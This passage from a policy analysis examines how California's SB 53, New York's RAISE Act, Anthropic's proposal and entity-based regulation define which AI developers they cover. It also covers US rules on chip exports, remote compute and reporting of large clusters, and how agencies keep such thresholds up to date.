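Under California's SB 53, each large developer posts its safety framework on its own website, so the law does not produce a similar list. Publishing a framework is also weak evidence that the law covers a company, since the Seoul signatories had already promised to publish something similar. The closest thing to a list is in Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law*, which estimates that the law covers five to eight companies and names five of them.

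| Company | Frontier Model Forum | Seoul commitments (original signatories) | White House accord | Brookings' examples for California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No | Not named |
| xAI | No | Yes | Yes | Not named |
| Nvidia | No | No | Yes | Not named |
| Mistral, Zhipu AI | No | Yes | No | Not named |
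| DeepSeek, Alibaba | No | No | No | Not named |

Only four companies are in every column. Microsoft's absence from the accord is odd, since it has a testing agreement with the government and belongs to the Forum. Nvidia's presence is also odd because, although it publishes models, its importance to frontier AI comes mainly from the chips it sells to other companies.

The Brookings estimate should be read with some caution. Brookings says that no current model meets California's compute threshold, which it places several orders of magnitude above existing training runs. However, Epoch AI had already estimated that xAI's Grok 3 was over the threshold, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported in October that outside analysts put a few models above it. Brookings seems to have counted companies by revenue alone, but the statute also requires a company to have a model above the threshold. On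 that test, xAI has a stronger claim to be on the list than some of the companies Brookings names.

DeepSeek and Alibaba are missing from all four lists, although The Decoder describes their models as only a little behind the American ones and far cheaper. The accord was between an American president and American companies, and the Forum admits only companies that apply. California's definitions don't mention nationality, so in principle they could apply to a Chinese developer. DeepSeek trained its 2024 model V3, which has about 37 billion active parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens. That took roughly 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of California's threshold. Its later models may have used much more computation. Even if one of them crossed the threshold, California would have trouble enforcing its law against a company with no staff or assets in the state.

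### The two tiers in California

SB 53 defines two tiers of developer. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained or started to train a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations on it. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. The California Department of Technology, which has to review these definitions, reproduces their wording.

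JD Supra's *California SB 53* turns this into a procedure for companies. A company first adds up the compute for every foundation model it has trained or modified, then checks its consolidated revenue for the previous year. If it passes both tests, it is a large frontier developer. If it passes only the compute test, it is a frontier developer. A company without a frontier model is neither, whatever its revenue. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, as the Carnegie Endowment points out, so the revenue test matters nearly as much as the compute threshold.

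The $500 million can come from any source. A company that earned it all from advertising or cloud storage would meet the test with its first frontier model, even if that model had earned nothing.

Affiliates are companies that control the developer, that the developer controls, or that have the same owner. Counting their revenues stops a large company from avoiding the threshold by putting its AI work in a subsidiary with no sales. If a lab has revenues of $40 million a year but belongs to a group with total revenues of $3 billion, the relevant figure is $3 billion, so the lab is a large frontier developer as long as it has a frontier model. If the group held only a small minority stake and did not control the lab, the figure would normally be $40 million. xAI is a real example of a lab that belongs to a larger group. It is now part of SpaceX, whose revenues from rockets and satellites are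 far above $500 million.

Legislators added the revenue test late in the bill's passage. In July 2025 the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee added a $100 million threshold to the definition of a large developer, to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups. By September the threshold had risen to $500 million and the requirement for independent audits had been dropped. The committee's later analysis describes both changes as concessions to opponents. The figure therefore reflects what legislators thought companies could afford, along with some bargaining, and nobody seems to have claimed that it marks a point at which a company's models become more dangerous.

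*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, notes that the law has inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois. New York's amended RAISE Act uses the same two tiers and the same $500 million revenue threshold, and Illinois appears to do so too. The three states differ more in what they require of developers than in which developers they cover. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 defined a large developer as one that had trained a frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training such models. This spending test would have covered some companies that fall below the current revenue threshold.

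### Research spending as an alternative

Anthropic (2026) proposed a test with two conditions in its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June and addressed mainly to the US federal government. A developer would have to build models that take more than 10^25 operations to train, and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

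The compute threshold is one-tenth of California's, so it would cover more models, but the financial threshold excludes smaller companies. A large company that fine-tunes a chatbot for its own customers would not normally count as a frontier lab. A lab with no sales would count if its research budget were large enough.

Anthropic counts only revenue derived from AI, whereas California counts all revenue. Anthropic's measure is closer to the purpose of the rule but harder to apply. For example, Google earns most of its money from advertising, and AI helps choose the advertisements, so an accountant could defend very different figures for how much of that revenue comes from AI. The choice of figure makes no difference for Google, which would pass the spending test anyway, but it could for a smaller company.

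PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models* describes an earlier Anthropic plan to cover companies with annual revenue of around $100 million, or with research or capital spending of around $1 billion. The later framework raises the revenue figure fivefold, as California did, and leaves out capital spending, which could matter for a company that buys a billion dollars' worth of chips but has a modest research budget. Any of these figures would cover Anthropic and its main rivals but exclude many smaller competitors. In autumn 2026 Anthropic gave members of Congress a draft bill based on the later framework, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

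### The case for regulating companies instead of models

California and Anthropic's framework both start with models, then narrow the category by company size. Ball and Ramakrishnan would start with the company. They think a law should apply to large AI developers as organisations, an approach they call entity-based regulation. Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale. Ball co-wrote the paper before joining the White House as a policy adviser and has since moved to OpenAI.

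They argue, in part, that it is getting harder to tell from a model's training what the finished system can do. They cite o1-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024. It could outperform many leading models at coding and mathematics, but it almost certainly fell below the compute threshold California was then considering. A company can also run dozens or hundreds of small models in parallel, each doing part of a job. A rule based on training compute would treat these as separate small models, though together they might be more dangerous than one large model. The risk also depends on the scaffolding around the models and on how much computing power the company lets them use when they run.

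Rules about a model's characteristics would not address risks that come from other sources. A foreign government might steal an unpublished training method and use it to build powerful models. An employee whom a company had not vetted properly might sabotage its safety systems. A company might quietly abolish the internal committee meant to prevent such incidents.

Two models can also be more dangerous together than separately. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with a very capable autonomous agent that has no unusual knowledge of biological weapons, and a much weaker model trained on dangerous unpublished data. Someone who examined each model separately might find nothing alarming. But if the agent can query the weaker model, the two may be able to plan and carry out something that neither could do alone. Whether that can happen depends on how the company controls access to its models,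 so a regulator would have to look at the company.

A rule that applied only to models with dangerous properties would also give developers a reason not to look for those properties. This would be a serious loss, because most of what the public knows about dangerous capabilities comes from developers' own tests. If the law instead covers companies based on their size, a worrying test result does not affect whether a company is covered, although it might still lead to further duties.

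Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that companies are easier to keep track of than models. A new leading model can appear every few weeks, while the group of companies with billions to spend on AI changes much more slowly. A legislator without technical training can follow a company's spending more easily than changes in how it trains models. The threshold would still need updating, but less often.

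Regulating the company also makes it less important to decide what counts as a new model. Developers constantly fine-tune, combine and adjust their models. If a law requires a report on each new model, someone has to decide which of these changes create one. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) notes that two models may differ by only a little fine-tuning, and that putting both through the full procedure may waste effort. It suggests that policymakers could regulate developers or families of models instead. Ball and Ramakrishnan would have a company report regularly on what it had discovered about any of its systems, and whenever it made a decision likely to bring a large gain in capability or a serious new risk.

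They compare AI with banking and medicines. American law regulates drugs largely one product at a time, which works because a drug maker's later conduct doesn't usually make a pill it has already sold more dangerous. Regulators supervise the whole bank because its products can become risky overnight if its internal procedures fail. An AI service that a company updates and monitors every day is more like a bank. The bank comparison fits open-weight models less well because, as with a pill, the developer's later conduct has little effect on the safety of a copy someone has already downloaded.

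### What the trigger would look like

Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample statutory wording that would cover any person or company that spent more than $1 billion on certain AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The research has to aim at models that can perform a wide range of intellectual tasks at around the human level or above, so a car manufacturer could spend billions on self-driving software without being covered. Ball's own draft statute defines "frontier AI research and development" very similarly.

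The paper gives $1 billion only as an illustration. It also suggests that a legislature could count only spending on compute, accept either of two kinds of spending, or require both.

A law can also use the models a company has trained to decide whether to cover it, and then regulate the whole company. For example, it could cover any developer that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and impose rules on that developer's security and internal governance. Ball and Ramakrishnan regard this as a sensible intermediate step. SB 53, which California passed a few months after their paper came out, is partly a law of this kind, because it covers developers based on the models they train and requires a safety framework that also addresses internal governance.

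### Objections

The most serious objection is that a small company could build a dangerous model. If models well behind the frontier could help people build biological weapons, a rule for companies that spend $1 billion would miss most of the danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this, and write that "we do not have any very good answer". If only a few smaller firms were building such models, separate rules might cover them. If many people could build or download them, a government might have to restrict who could possess or use powerful models. They think this would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. They would rely more on strengthening infrastructure against attack, partly using frontier models.

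They reply that the largest developers would need special rules even in that world, because new kinds of risk are likely to appear first at the frontier. That seems right, but it supports entity-based regulation only as one part of a larger system, and it doesn't justify exempting a small company whose model has already proved dangerous.

A spending test can also cover a company that has only harmless models, such as one that spends $2 billion on a failed attempt to catch up with OpenAI. How much this matters depends on what the law requires. An annual report on its research would be a small expense for a company with that budget, and the government might want to know about such attempts in case one succeeds. Constant inspection would be much harder to justify. California and Anthropic both avoid most of the problem by adding a compute threshold, which a company with only weak models is less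 likely to cross.

Adding a second condition has its own drawback, because a developer is then exempt if it fails either test. California's large tier misses efficient models because of its compute threshold and companies with little revenue because of its revenue threshold. A law that covered developers who met *either* condition would miss fewer dangerous models but catch more harmless ones.

Revenue can also lag behind capability, because a lab may work for years before it sells anything. When Ilya Sutskever and two colleagues founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, they announced that safe superintelligence would be its first product. A revenue test would exclude a company that kept to that plan until after it had built superintelligence. The best argument for including research spending in the test is that a developer has to pay for chips and staff before it has anything to sell.

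Research spending is harder to check than revenue, which auditors examine and tax authorities also have an interest in. A private start-up usually keeps its research budget secret and has some freedom in deciding what to call research. If it buys chips that will last five years and uses half of them to serve customers, it could reasonably calculate its research spending for the year in more than one way. Spending plans are even harder to verify, because a company can change its budget.

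Critics also worry that companies would divide their spending among subsidiaries to keep each below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have dealt with this tactic in many other fields. For instance, banking regulators ask who controls a group of companies, and labour law can treat closely connected businesses as a single employer. With so few companies at the frontier, an attempt to hide one would also be fairly obvious.

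### A start-up with little revenue

A hypothetical start-up has raised $3 billion from investors and earns $15 million a year from a few early customers. In 2027 it trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. If its chips can perform 10^15 operations a second and run at 40 per cent of that speed, the final training run takes about 139 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that costs roughly $280 million. Failed experiments, data and salaries bring its research spending for the year to $1.4 billion.

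In California, the start-up becomes a frontier developer when it begins training, because it intends to use more than 10^26 operations. It would need more than 33 times its present revenue to count as a large frontier developer. Under Anthropic's framework, it would have the same duties as OpenAI because it spends more than $1 billion on research. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording would cover it as soon as it planned to spend that much in 2027, possibly before it had bought any chips.

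The result of the spending test depends on how economical the company is. A second start-up might train an equally large model but run fewer experiments and employ fewer people, so its research costs only $400 million. The table also includes two other imaginary companies to illustrate the objections about rich companies and small ones.

| Company | Annual revenue | Research spending | Largest training run | California's tier | Anthropic's framework | Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording |
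|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-funded start-up | $15 million | $1.4 billion | 2 × 10^26 | Frontier developer | Inside | Inside |
| Economical start-up | $15 million | $400 million | 2 × 10^26 | Frontier developer | Outside | Outside |
| Large company with weak models | $20 billion | $1.5 billion | 5 × 10^24 | None | Outside | Inside |
| Small firm with a dangerous distilled model | $5 million | $20 million | 6 × 10^23 | None | Outside | Outside |

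A threshold of $1 billion in research spending may be too high to cover every company with a frontier model, as the economical start-up shows. New York's discarded test of $100 million in compute costs would have covered both start-ups, since the final run alone cost $280 million. California at least puts both in its lower tier. None of these tests would cover the small firm, because its model took little compute and money.

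Timing can also make a large difference because California's test uses revenue from the preceding calendar year. Suppose the well-funded start-up releases its model widely in March 2028 and earns $2 billion by the end of that year. It would not become a large frontier developer until 1 January 2029, at least a year after it trained the model and nine months after the public began using it.

### The White House accord and its auditors

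The September 2026 accord applies to the six companies whose leaders signed it and uses none of these tests. It originally set no deadlines, but the Trump administration's AI task force met the signatories on 3 December and agreed some with them. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 to monitor the safety of their models.

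The December deadline therefore applies to Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Reports in September had named xAI, but the White House statement names SpaceX, presumably because it now owns xAI. The deadline does not apply to Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral or DeepSeek. A start-up that built the world's most capable model in January would not have to hire anyone unless it chose to sign.

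The companies also agreed to announce by the end of December how they would monitor whether their models enter other computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027 they are supposed to have minimum internal standards in place, and they "will aim" to have an independent committee of each company's board meet to review compliance. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) points out that the accord has no penalties for missing a deadline.

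A list of signatories is easy to use because nobody has to estimate training compute or argue about revenue to find out who is on it. But the list won't change as the industry does. Nvidia would still be on it if it stopped making models, and a new leading company would be missing until it signed. Open Magazine reports that the administration is considering whether to give the accord legal force. If it does, it will probably need to define which companies are covered, because a law that bound only six named companies would be easy to challenge and would soon be out of date.

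## Training infrastructure and its many uses

The tests described so far apply to a model or to the company behind it. Governments have also written rules about the machines used for training, since training a frontier model requires a very large number of chips. These rules are complicated by the many other uses of the same machines.

### What a training cluster consists of

A training cluster is a large group of computers working on one job. Most of the arithmetic is done by accelerators, chips designed to do many multiplications at once, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Each chip handles a small share of the training text or one slice of the model, and the chips have to combine their results at every step. For a model the size of Meta's largest Llama 3, with 405 billion parameters, one set of adjustments to the weights takes up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per number. A single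 link of 100 gigabits a second would take 65 seconds to carry it, and the chips would be idle for much of that time. Engineers therefore give each machine several fast links that work in parallel.

The chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, so a site's power supply and cooling limit how many it can hold. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates that xAI's Colossus 2 site in Memphis, Tennessee, has 946 megawatts (MW) of power for its computing hardware and cost $35.8 billion. Its Nvidia B200 and B300 chips have the combined peak speed of about 1.1 million H100s, an older Nvidia chip that Epoch uses as a unit. Chillers and large fans cool the site. xAI installed gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get approval faster. Workers began clearing land in February 2025, the first 110,000 chips were probably running by October, and the site reached its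 present size in June 2026.

In September 2026 Colossus 2 had the highest power capacity of any AI data centre that Epoch AI tracked, but by November it had fallen to second place. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks New Carlisle, an Amazon site in Indiana that Anthropic uses, first at about 1,037 MW. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, is third at 824 MW, about as much power as the city of San Diego uses on average. About 80 per cent of Epoch's estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so New Carlisle's 10 per cent lead over Colossus 2 is far from certain. Microsoft plans a site in Wisconsin with more than twice New Carlisle's capacity, to be completed in 2028.

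Power is only a rough guide to computing capacity. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* (2026) still called Colossus 2 the world's largest in November, apparently because the paper ranked sites by computing capacity. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 170 MW of power and the computing capacity of 81,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026). That is 18 per cent of Colossus 2's power but only 7 per cent of its computing capacity, because the Huawei chips do less computation per watt.

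### The same chips train models and run them

People can call training infrastructure dual use for three reasons. The chips that train a model can also run it. One cluster can serve scientists, businesses and armed forces. And the same hardware can train a useful model or a dangerous one.

The overlap between training and running is easy to put into numbers. Of the six or so operations that training takes per parameter for each token, generating text needs only the two that make the prediction. The compute used to train a model with *P* parameters on *D* tokens could therefore generate 3*D* tokens:

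6 × *P* × *D* = 2 × *P* × (3*D*)

For the largest Llama 3 model, with its 15.6 trillion training tokens, that makes about 47 trillion.

The ratio of three to one also holds for a mixture-of-experts model, as long as *P* counts only the active parameters. The formula leaves out the computation needed to refer back to earlier text, which grows with the length of a conversation. A model generates one token at a time, so its chips spend much of their time fetching weights from memory instead of calculating. The most optimistic assumption is therefore that the chips are as efficient at generating text as at training. If they were only a quarter as efficient, the total would be about 12 trillion tokens.

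A cluster of about 18,500 H100s could train the Llama model in 60 days at 40 per cent of its top speed. If the cluster then generated text at the same efficiency, it would produce about 9 million tokens a second. At 50 tokens a second each, that is enough for 180,000 conversations or software agents at once, or 45,000 at a quarter of the efficiency. The lab wouldn't need new machines. It would copy the model's 810 gigabytes of weights onto each group of about 16 chips, and each group could handle many conversations at the same time.

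A lab that trains a model capable of skilled work could therefore have tens of thousands of copies working almost immediately. A thief who stole the weights but had only a few hundred chips could run far fewer copies. American export officials worry about both uses of the chips. In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls for the Commerce Department, warned about the use of American chips for "training and inference of Chinese AI models".

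A company that built a large data centre to answer customers' questions could also use part of it for a month to train a model, so a count of its chips doesn't show whether it develops models. Reinforcement learning makes training and inference even harder to separate, because much of its computing is inference that generates the model's attempts at problems.

### One cluster, many customers

SpaceXAI owns the chips at Colossus 2 but shares them with Anthropic, a direct competitor, and with Cursor, which makes a programming tool. Epoch notes that a data centre's operator can divide it among users or run many jobs in parallel. A site with a million chips may therefore not be running any job as large as a frontier training run.

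American policy documents describe a similar mix of uses. A presidential order of July 2025, printed in the Federal Register (2025), defines a "Data Center Project" as a facility that needs more than 100 MW of new power for AI inference, training, simulation or synthetic data generation. Six months earlier, President Biden's order *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025) linked AI to military capabilities, logistics, intelligence analysis and cybersecurity.

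Scientists use the same kind of chips that companies use for chatbots. The Arc Institute, for example, trained its DNA model Evo 2 on Nvidia hardware. These chips suit only some older kinds of scientific computing, because many physical simulations need high-precision arithmetic, at which the newest AI chips are comparatively weak. But as more scientific work relies on neural networks, it gets harder to restrict chips for one purpose without restricting them for the others.

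### Why the hardware can't show what a model will do

Evo 2 also illustrates an awkward kind of dual use. If its developers had replaced some of the training data with the viral genomes they left out, training would have required the same amount of computation, time and electricity, but the model might have been considerably more dangerous.

A training run's hardware needs depend on the size of the model and the amount of data, and hardly at all on what the data is about. Someone watching a site's power consumption might be able to estimate the size of a run, but could not tell whether the model was learning to repair software or attack it. In practice, it would probably learn both. To find out, inspectors would need access to the data or the finished model, and they would again face the difficulties of testing for capability.

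### Reporting large clusters

The US order of October 2023, which also created the category of dual-use foundation model, required owners to report large clusters as well as models. Data Center Dynamics' *Biden AI executive order says companies will have to report large compute* quotes the clause. It applied to anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a cluster that met three conditions:

- its machines were together in a single data centre;
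- links of more than 100 gigabits a second connected them, directly or through one another;
- its theoretical top speed was at least 10^20 operations a second.

The owner had to report the cluster's location and total computing power. This threshold fits well with the order's threshold for models, which was 10^26 operations. At 40 per cent of its top speed, a cluster of exactly the reportable size would reach 10^26 in:

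10^26 ÷ (10^20 × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

So the clause covered roughly the clusters that could train a reportable model within a month. A cluster with a fifth of the capacity could train the same model in about five months, but its owner would not have to report the cluster.

A chip's speed in operations per second also depends on the precision of the numbers it processes. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and twice as many on 8-bit numbers, so reaching 10^20 takes about 100,000 chips at 16 bits and 50,000 at 8 bits. The clause didn't specify a precision, and Huawei's Horinger site would be above the threshold at 8 bits but below it at 16. Colossus 1 was the first site in Epoch AI's record of the largest data centres to reach the capacity of 100,000 H100s, in September 2024, nearly a year after the order.

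According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, the order required the Commerce Department to set and regularly update its own technical conditions for clusters and models. The department proposed a rule in September 2024. Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024) describes a quarterly notification that would cover a company's plans for the next six months, followed by questions from the government. The proposal kept the threshold of 10^20 but raised the minimum network speed from 100 to 300 gigabits a second, which would have exempted clusters with slower links (Mayer Brown, 2024). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

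Because the owner and the user of a computer are often different people, the 2023 order (Federal Register, 2023) also required the department to set standards for foreign companies that resell American cloud services. These resellers would have to verify foreign customers' identities and keep records of their names, payment details and the internet addresses they logged in from. The stated purpose was to find malicious hackers, but the same records could help officials identify who was renting enough chips to train a large model.

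### Controls on chips and weights

Export controls set thresholds for individual chips. The United States restricted supercomputer exports in the 1990s and began restricting exports of chips used for AI in October 2022. A year later it revised the thresholds, which it states in "total processing performance" (TPP), a chip's top speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 at either 8 or 16 bits, so the measure avoids the ambiguity in the cluster rule.

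Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023) explains that the strictest category covers any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800. It also covers chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 if they have a high "performance density", which is roughly the TPP divided by the area of the chip. Without the density test, a buyer could have combined many small chips to match a large one. The government justified the controls by citing China's military modernisation, including weapons of mass destruction, and human rights abuses. The thresholds are based on the chip's specifications and don't distinguish military from civilian uses.

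In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which divided countries into tiers and would have extended these controls to most of the world. Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains that countries in the middle tier faced a cap on chips, which they could raise by meeting security standards or making an agreement with the US government. Countries under arms embargoes, such as China and Russia, could not import advanced chips.

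The rule also restricted exports of model weights, which can be stolen on a few hard drives, for the first time. It used the compute threshold from the 2023 definition of a large model, 10^26 operations, to decide which weights needed a licence. Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) notes that the control covered only certain closed-weight models. A developer would have needed a licence to send closed weights to many foreign data centres, but could have published the same weights without one. The Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, two days before companies had to start complying with some of its main requirements.

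### The rules in force since November 2026

The United States still normally refuses to license its most advanced chips for export to China. Since January 2026, however, it has considered applications for the next level down, including the Nvidia H200 and AMD's MI325X, case by case, according to BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) gives the upper limit as a TPP of 21,000, with a further limit on memory bandwidth. The conditions in the Federal Register (2026) limit shipments of a product to China and Macau to half of what the maker ships to US customers. The buyer must also screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote use.

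Chinese companies could still rent chips in other countries. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier official advice that export rules did not cover computing services, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. A new rule reversed this on 19 November 2026. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) sets out the main requirement, which applies worldwide. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its advanced chips are going to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

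The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates 12 million TPP to about 750 H100s or H200s. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* equates it to 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. Both figures can be right, because the newer chips are more than twice as fast. As the table shows, 12 million TPP is tiny by the standards of a frontier lab. The table's speeds are for 16-bit arithmetic, and its times assume that one training run uses the whole capacity at 40 per cent of its top speed.

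| Computing capacity | Top speed (operations a second) | Time to reach 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 750 H100s, the limit in the November 2026 rule | 7.4 × 10^17 | Nearly 11 years |
| Huawei's Horinger site | 8 × 10^19 | 36 days |
| The reporting threshold of October 2023 | 10^20 | 29 days |
| Colossus 2 | 1.1 × 10^21 | 2.6 days |

A Chinese company that rented 750 H100s could not train a frontier model in any useful time, but it could repeat the training of DeepSeek's V3, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, in a little over four months. The threshold therefore seems aimed at Chinese AI development in general, not only at the frontier. The rule's wording could mislead readers about this, because it uses the current administration's name for AI, "super intelligence", and defines even a weak AI model as an "SI model".

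The rule also covers several ways around the limit. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that capacity at linked sites is counted together if the sites share work as a single system. A customer from an unrestricted country also counts if it trains or provides models for a restricted company. The supplier must obtain information about the data centre's checks on its customers, and if the data centre refuses, the supplier is presumed to have known of a forbidden use. Data centres that already served restricted companies have until mid-February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence.

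Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, because the government thinks middlemen there are more likely to divert them. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies. The same rule formally abolished the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights. The United States now controls exports of chips and some rental of computing power, but has no general export control on the weights of frontier models.

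The legal basis for the control on renting is uncertain. WilmerHale points out that BIS had supported a bill to extend export controls to remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the extra power. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it has not become law. A company that challenged the rule could argue that BIS lacks the power to control renting without it.

### How well infrastructure marks out the frontier

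Owning a large cluster doesn't make a company a frontier lab. Amazon and Microsoft build data centres for other companies' models, and a property developer could own the world's largest cluster without employing any AI researchers. Anthropic, which nearly everyone counts as a frontier lab, uses machines that belong to Amazon and SpaceXAI. The 2023 order required the owner of a cluster to report it, and only the separate clause on models covered a developer that rented one. California's law avoids this problem because it is based on how much computing power a developer has used, regardless of who owns the chips.

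A developer can also spread training over several sites. Under the 2023 order, two data centres with 6 × 10^19 operations a second each would both have been exempt, though together they could reach 10^26 operations in 24 days. The sites have to exchange updates over longer, slower links, but researchers have found ways to exchange them less often, and the largest runs may outgrow any single site. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that the largest run within two years could use the equivalent of 2.5 million H100s, while Colossus 2 should have about 1.8 million after its expansion in 2027. The November 2026 rule counts linked sites together, which is a clear improvement, although officials then have to find out how the sites are working together.

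Controls on hardware also affect people who have no interest in frontier AI. A Malaysian weather service that wants advanced chips for its forecasts now needs an American licence, while an American company that buys the same chips for a nearby data centre only has to file monthly reports. The government made one exception for harmless use, which lets companies provide computing power to restricted customers without a licence if it is only for "commercial recommender systems", which suggest products or videos. The companies have to report what the chips are for, because this can't be determined from the chips themselves.

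Strict rules may not stop determined buyers either. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that the United States suspects Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Small shipments of chips are much easier to hide than a data centre. American controls also have little influence over a site like Horinger, which uses Huawei's own chips.

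Defenders of hardware rules reply that large clusters are few, visible and costly, which is largely true. Epoch, a small research organisation, tracks the construction of data centres using satellite images, building permits and company documents, and can estimate a site's power from the cooling equipment on its roof. By September 2026 it was tracking 86 sites, with an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity. A company also cannot spend $36 billion on one site without its bankers, its electricity supplier and most local residents knowing. A government with inspectors and legal powers should therefore be able to find most of the remaining sites.

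The argument is weaker for clusters just large enough to train a frontier model. At Colossus 2's efficiency, a cluster that performs 10^20 operations a second now needs only about 86 MW of power and $3.3 billion of equipment and buildings. Epoch says that data centres below 100 MW are harder to find. A cluster that could reach the American compute threshold in a month may therefore be small enough to be missed in overhead imagery, though only a few companies and governments could afford one.

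Information about a cluster is most useful for checking a developer's claims about its models. A company with 18,500 H100s running at full speed with 16-bit arithmetic could perform at most about 9.5 × 10^25 operations in 60 days. If inspectors knew that the company had no other machines and had trained a model in that time, they could be confident, without seeing any of its code, that the run used fewer than 10^26 operations. If the company had ten times as many chips, inspectors would have to ask how many it had used and for how long.

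## How a definition is kept up to date

Every fixed number in these definitions will eventually become outdated. As training runs grow and methods improve, a compute threshold ends up covering harmless models, missing dangerous ones, or both. How quickly a government can update the number depends largely on whether it is in a statute or a regulation.

### Statutes and regulations

A statute is a law that a legislature passes. A regulation is a rule that a government agency issues, usually under authority from a statute. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that a regulation can clarify a statute's definition or add detail to it, but generally can't override it.

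A regulation is easier to change than a statute because the agency doesn't need a majority of legislators, and it often employs specialists who follow the subject full time. A regulation is also easier to challenge, because a company can argue in court that the agency misread the statute or exceeded its powers, and neither argument works against a definition the legislature wrote.

Many laws define a term broadly and let an agency fill in the details. *Defining “Frontier AI”* (Van Arsdale and Frazier, 2023) gives the example of the federal pesticide law, which defines "pest" to include any organism that the head of the Environmental Protection Agency declares to be one. When a new organism becomes a nuisance, the agency can add it without going back to Congress. A law on frontier models could likewise describe the category in general terms and let an agency set the figures.

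### How long a new rule takes

To change a regulation, a US federal agency normally has to publish its proposal, give the public time to comment, respond to the comments and publish a final rule. The rule then takes effect at least 30 to 60 days later. A White House office called OIRA also reviews economically significant rules, which typically adds several months.

Van Arsdale and Frazier report that estimates for the whole process range from six months to more than four years. The average is 1.5 years at the Department of Transportation and 3.5 years at the Food and Drug Administration, though a minor change to a definition might take less time. At the growth rate in Epoch AI's median scenario, the largest training run would be about ten times larger after 1.5 years and about 200 times larger after 3.5 years. If an agency based a compute threshold on the largest run at the time of its proposal,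 the threshold would be outdated by the time the rule took effect.

The Commerce Department never finished the rule that was meant to replace the 2023 executive order's placeholder of 10^26 operations. The department took almost 11 months to propose the rule, and President Trump revoked the order four months later.

An agency can skip some or all of these steps for "good cause". In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security waived the usual 30-day wait for a rule on exports of AI chips to China. A more encouraging precedent for frequent updates comes from farming. For decades, an agency set weekly limits on how much of certain crops could be sold, without the usual notice, because it could not predict markets and weather a month ahead. Van Arsdale and Frazier cite a 1992 federal appeals court case about this practice as an example of a permissible exception. An agency that had to keep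 up with AI releases could make a similar argument, but it would be safer if Congress wrote a faster procedure into the law.

When an agency refers to an outside technical standard in a regulation, it also has to name a particular version, so the regulation doesn't change automatically when the standard is updated. A regulation that defined frontier models by their score on a benchmark index would therefore keep using the old edition after a new one replaced it. Congress can include future editions, as it did when it defined "drug" partly by reference to the United States Pharmacopoeia, a reference work on medicines.

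### The case of the small electric motor

A federal energy law requires the Department of Energy to set efficiency standards for "small electric motors", but the law's definition doesn't settle exactly how small a motor has to be. In 2010 the department issued a regulation that covered motors from 0.25 to 3 horsepower. A trade association of electrical manufacturers sued, arguing that a motor of more than 1 horsepower was not small.

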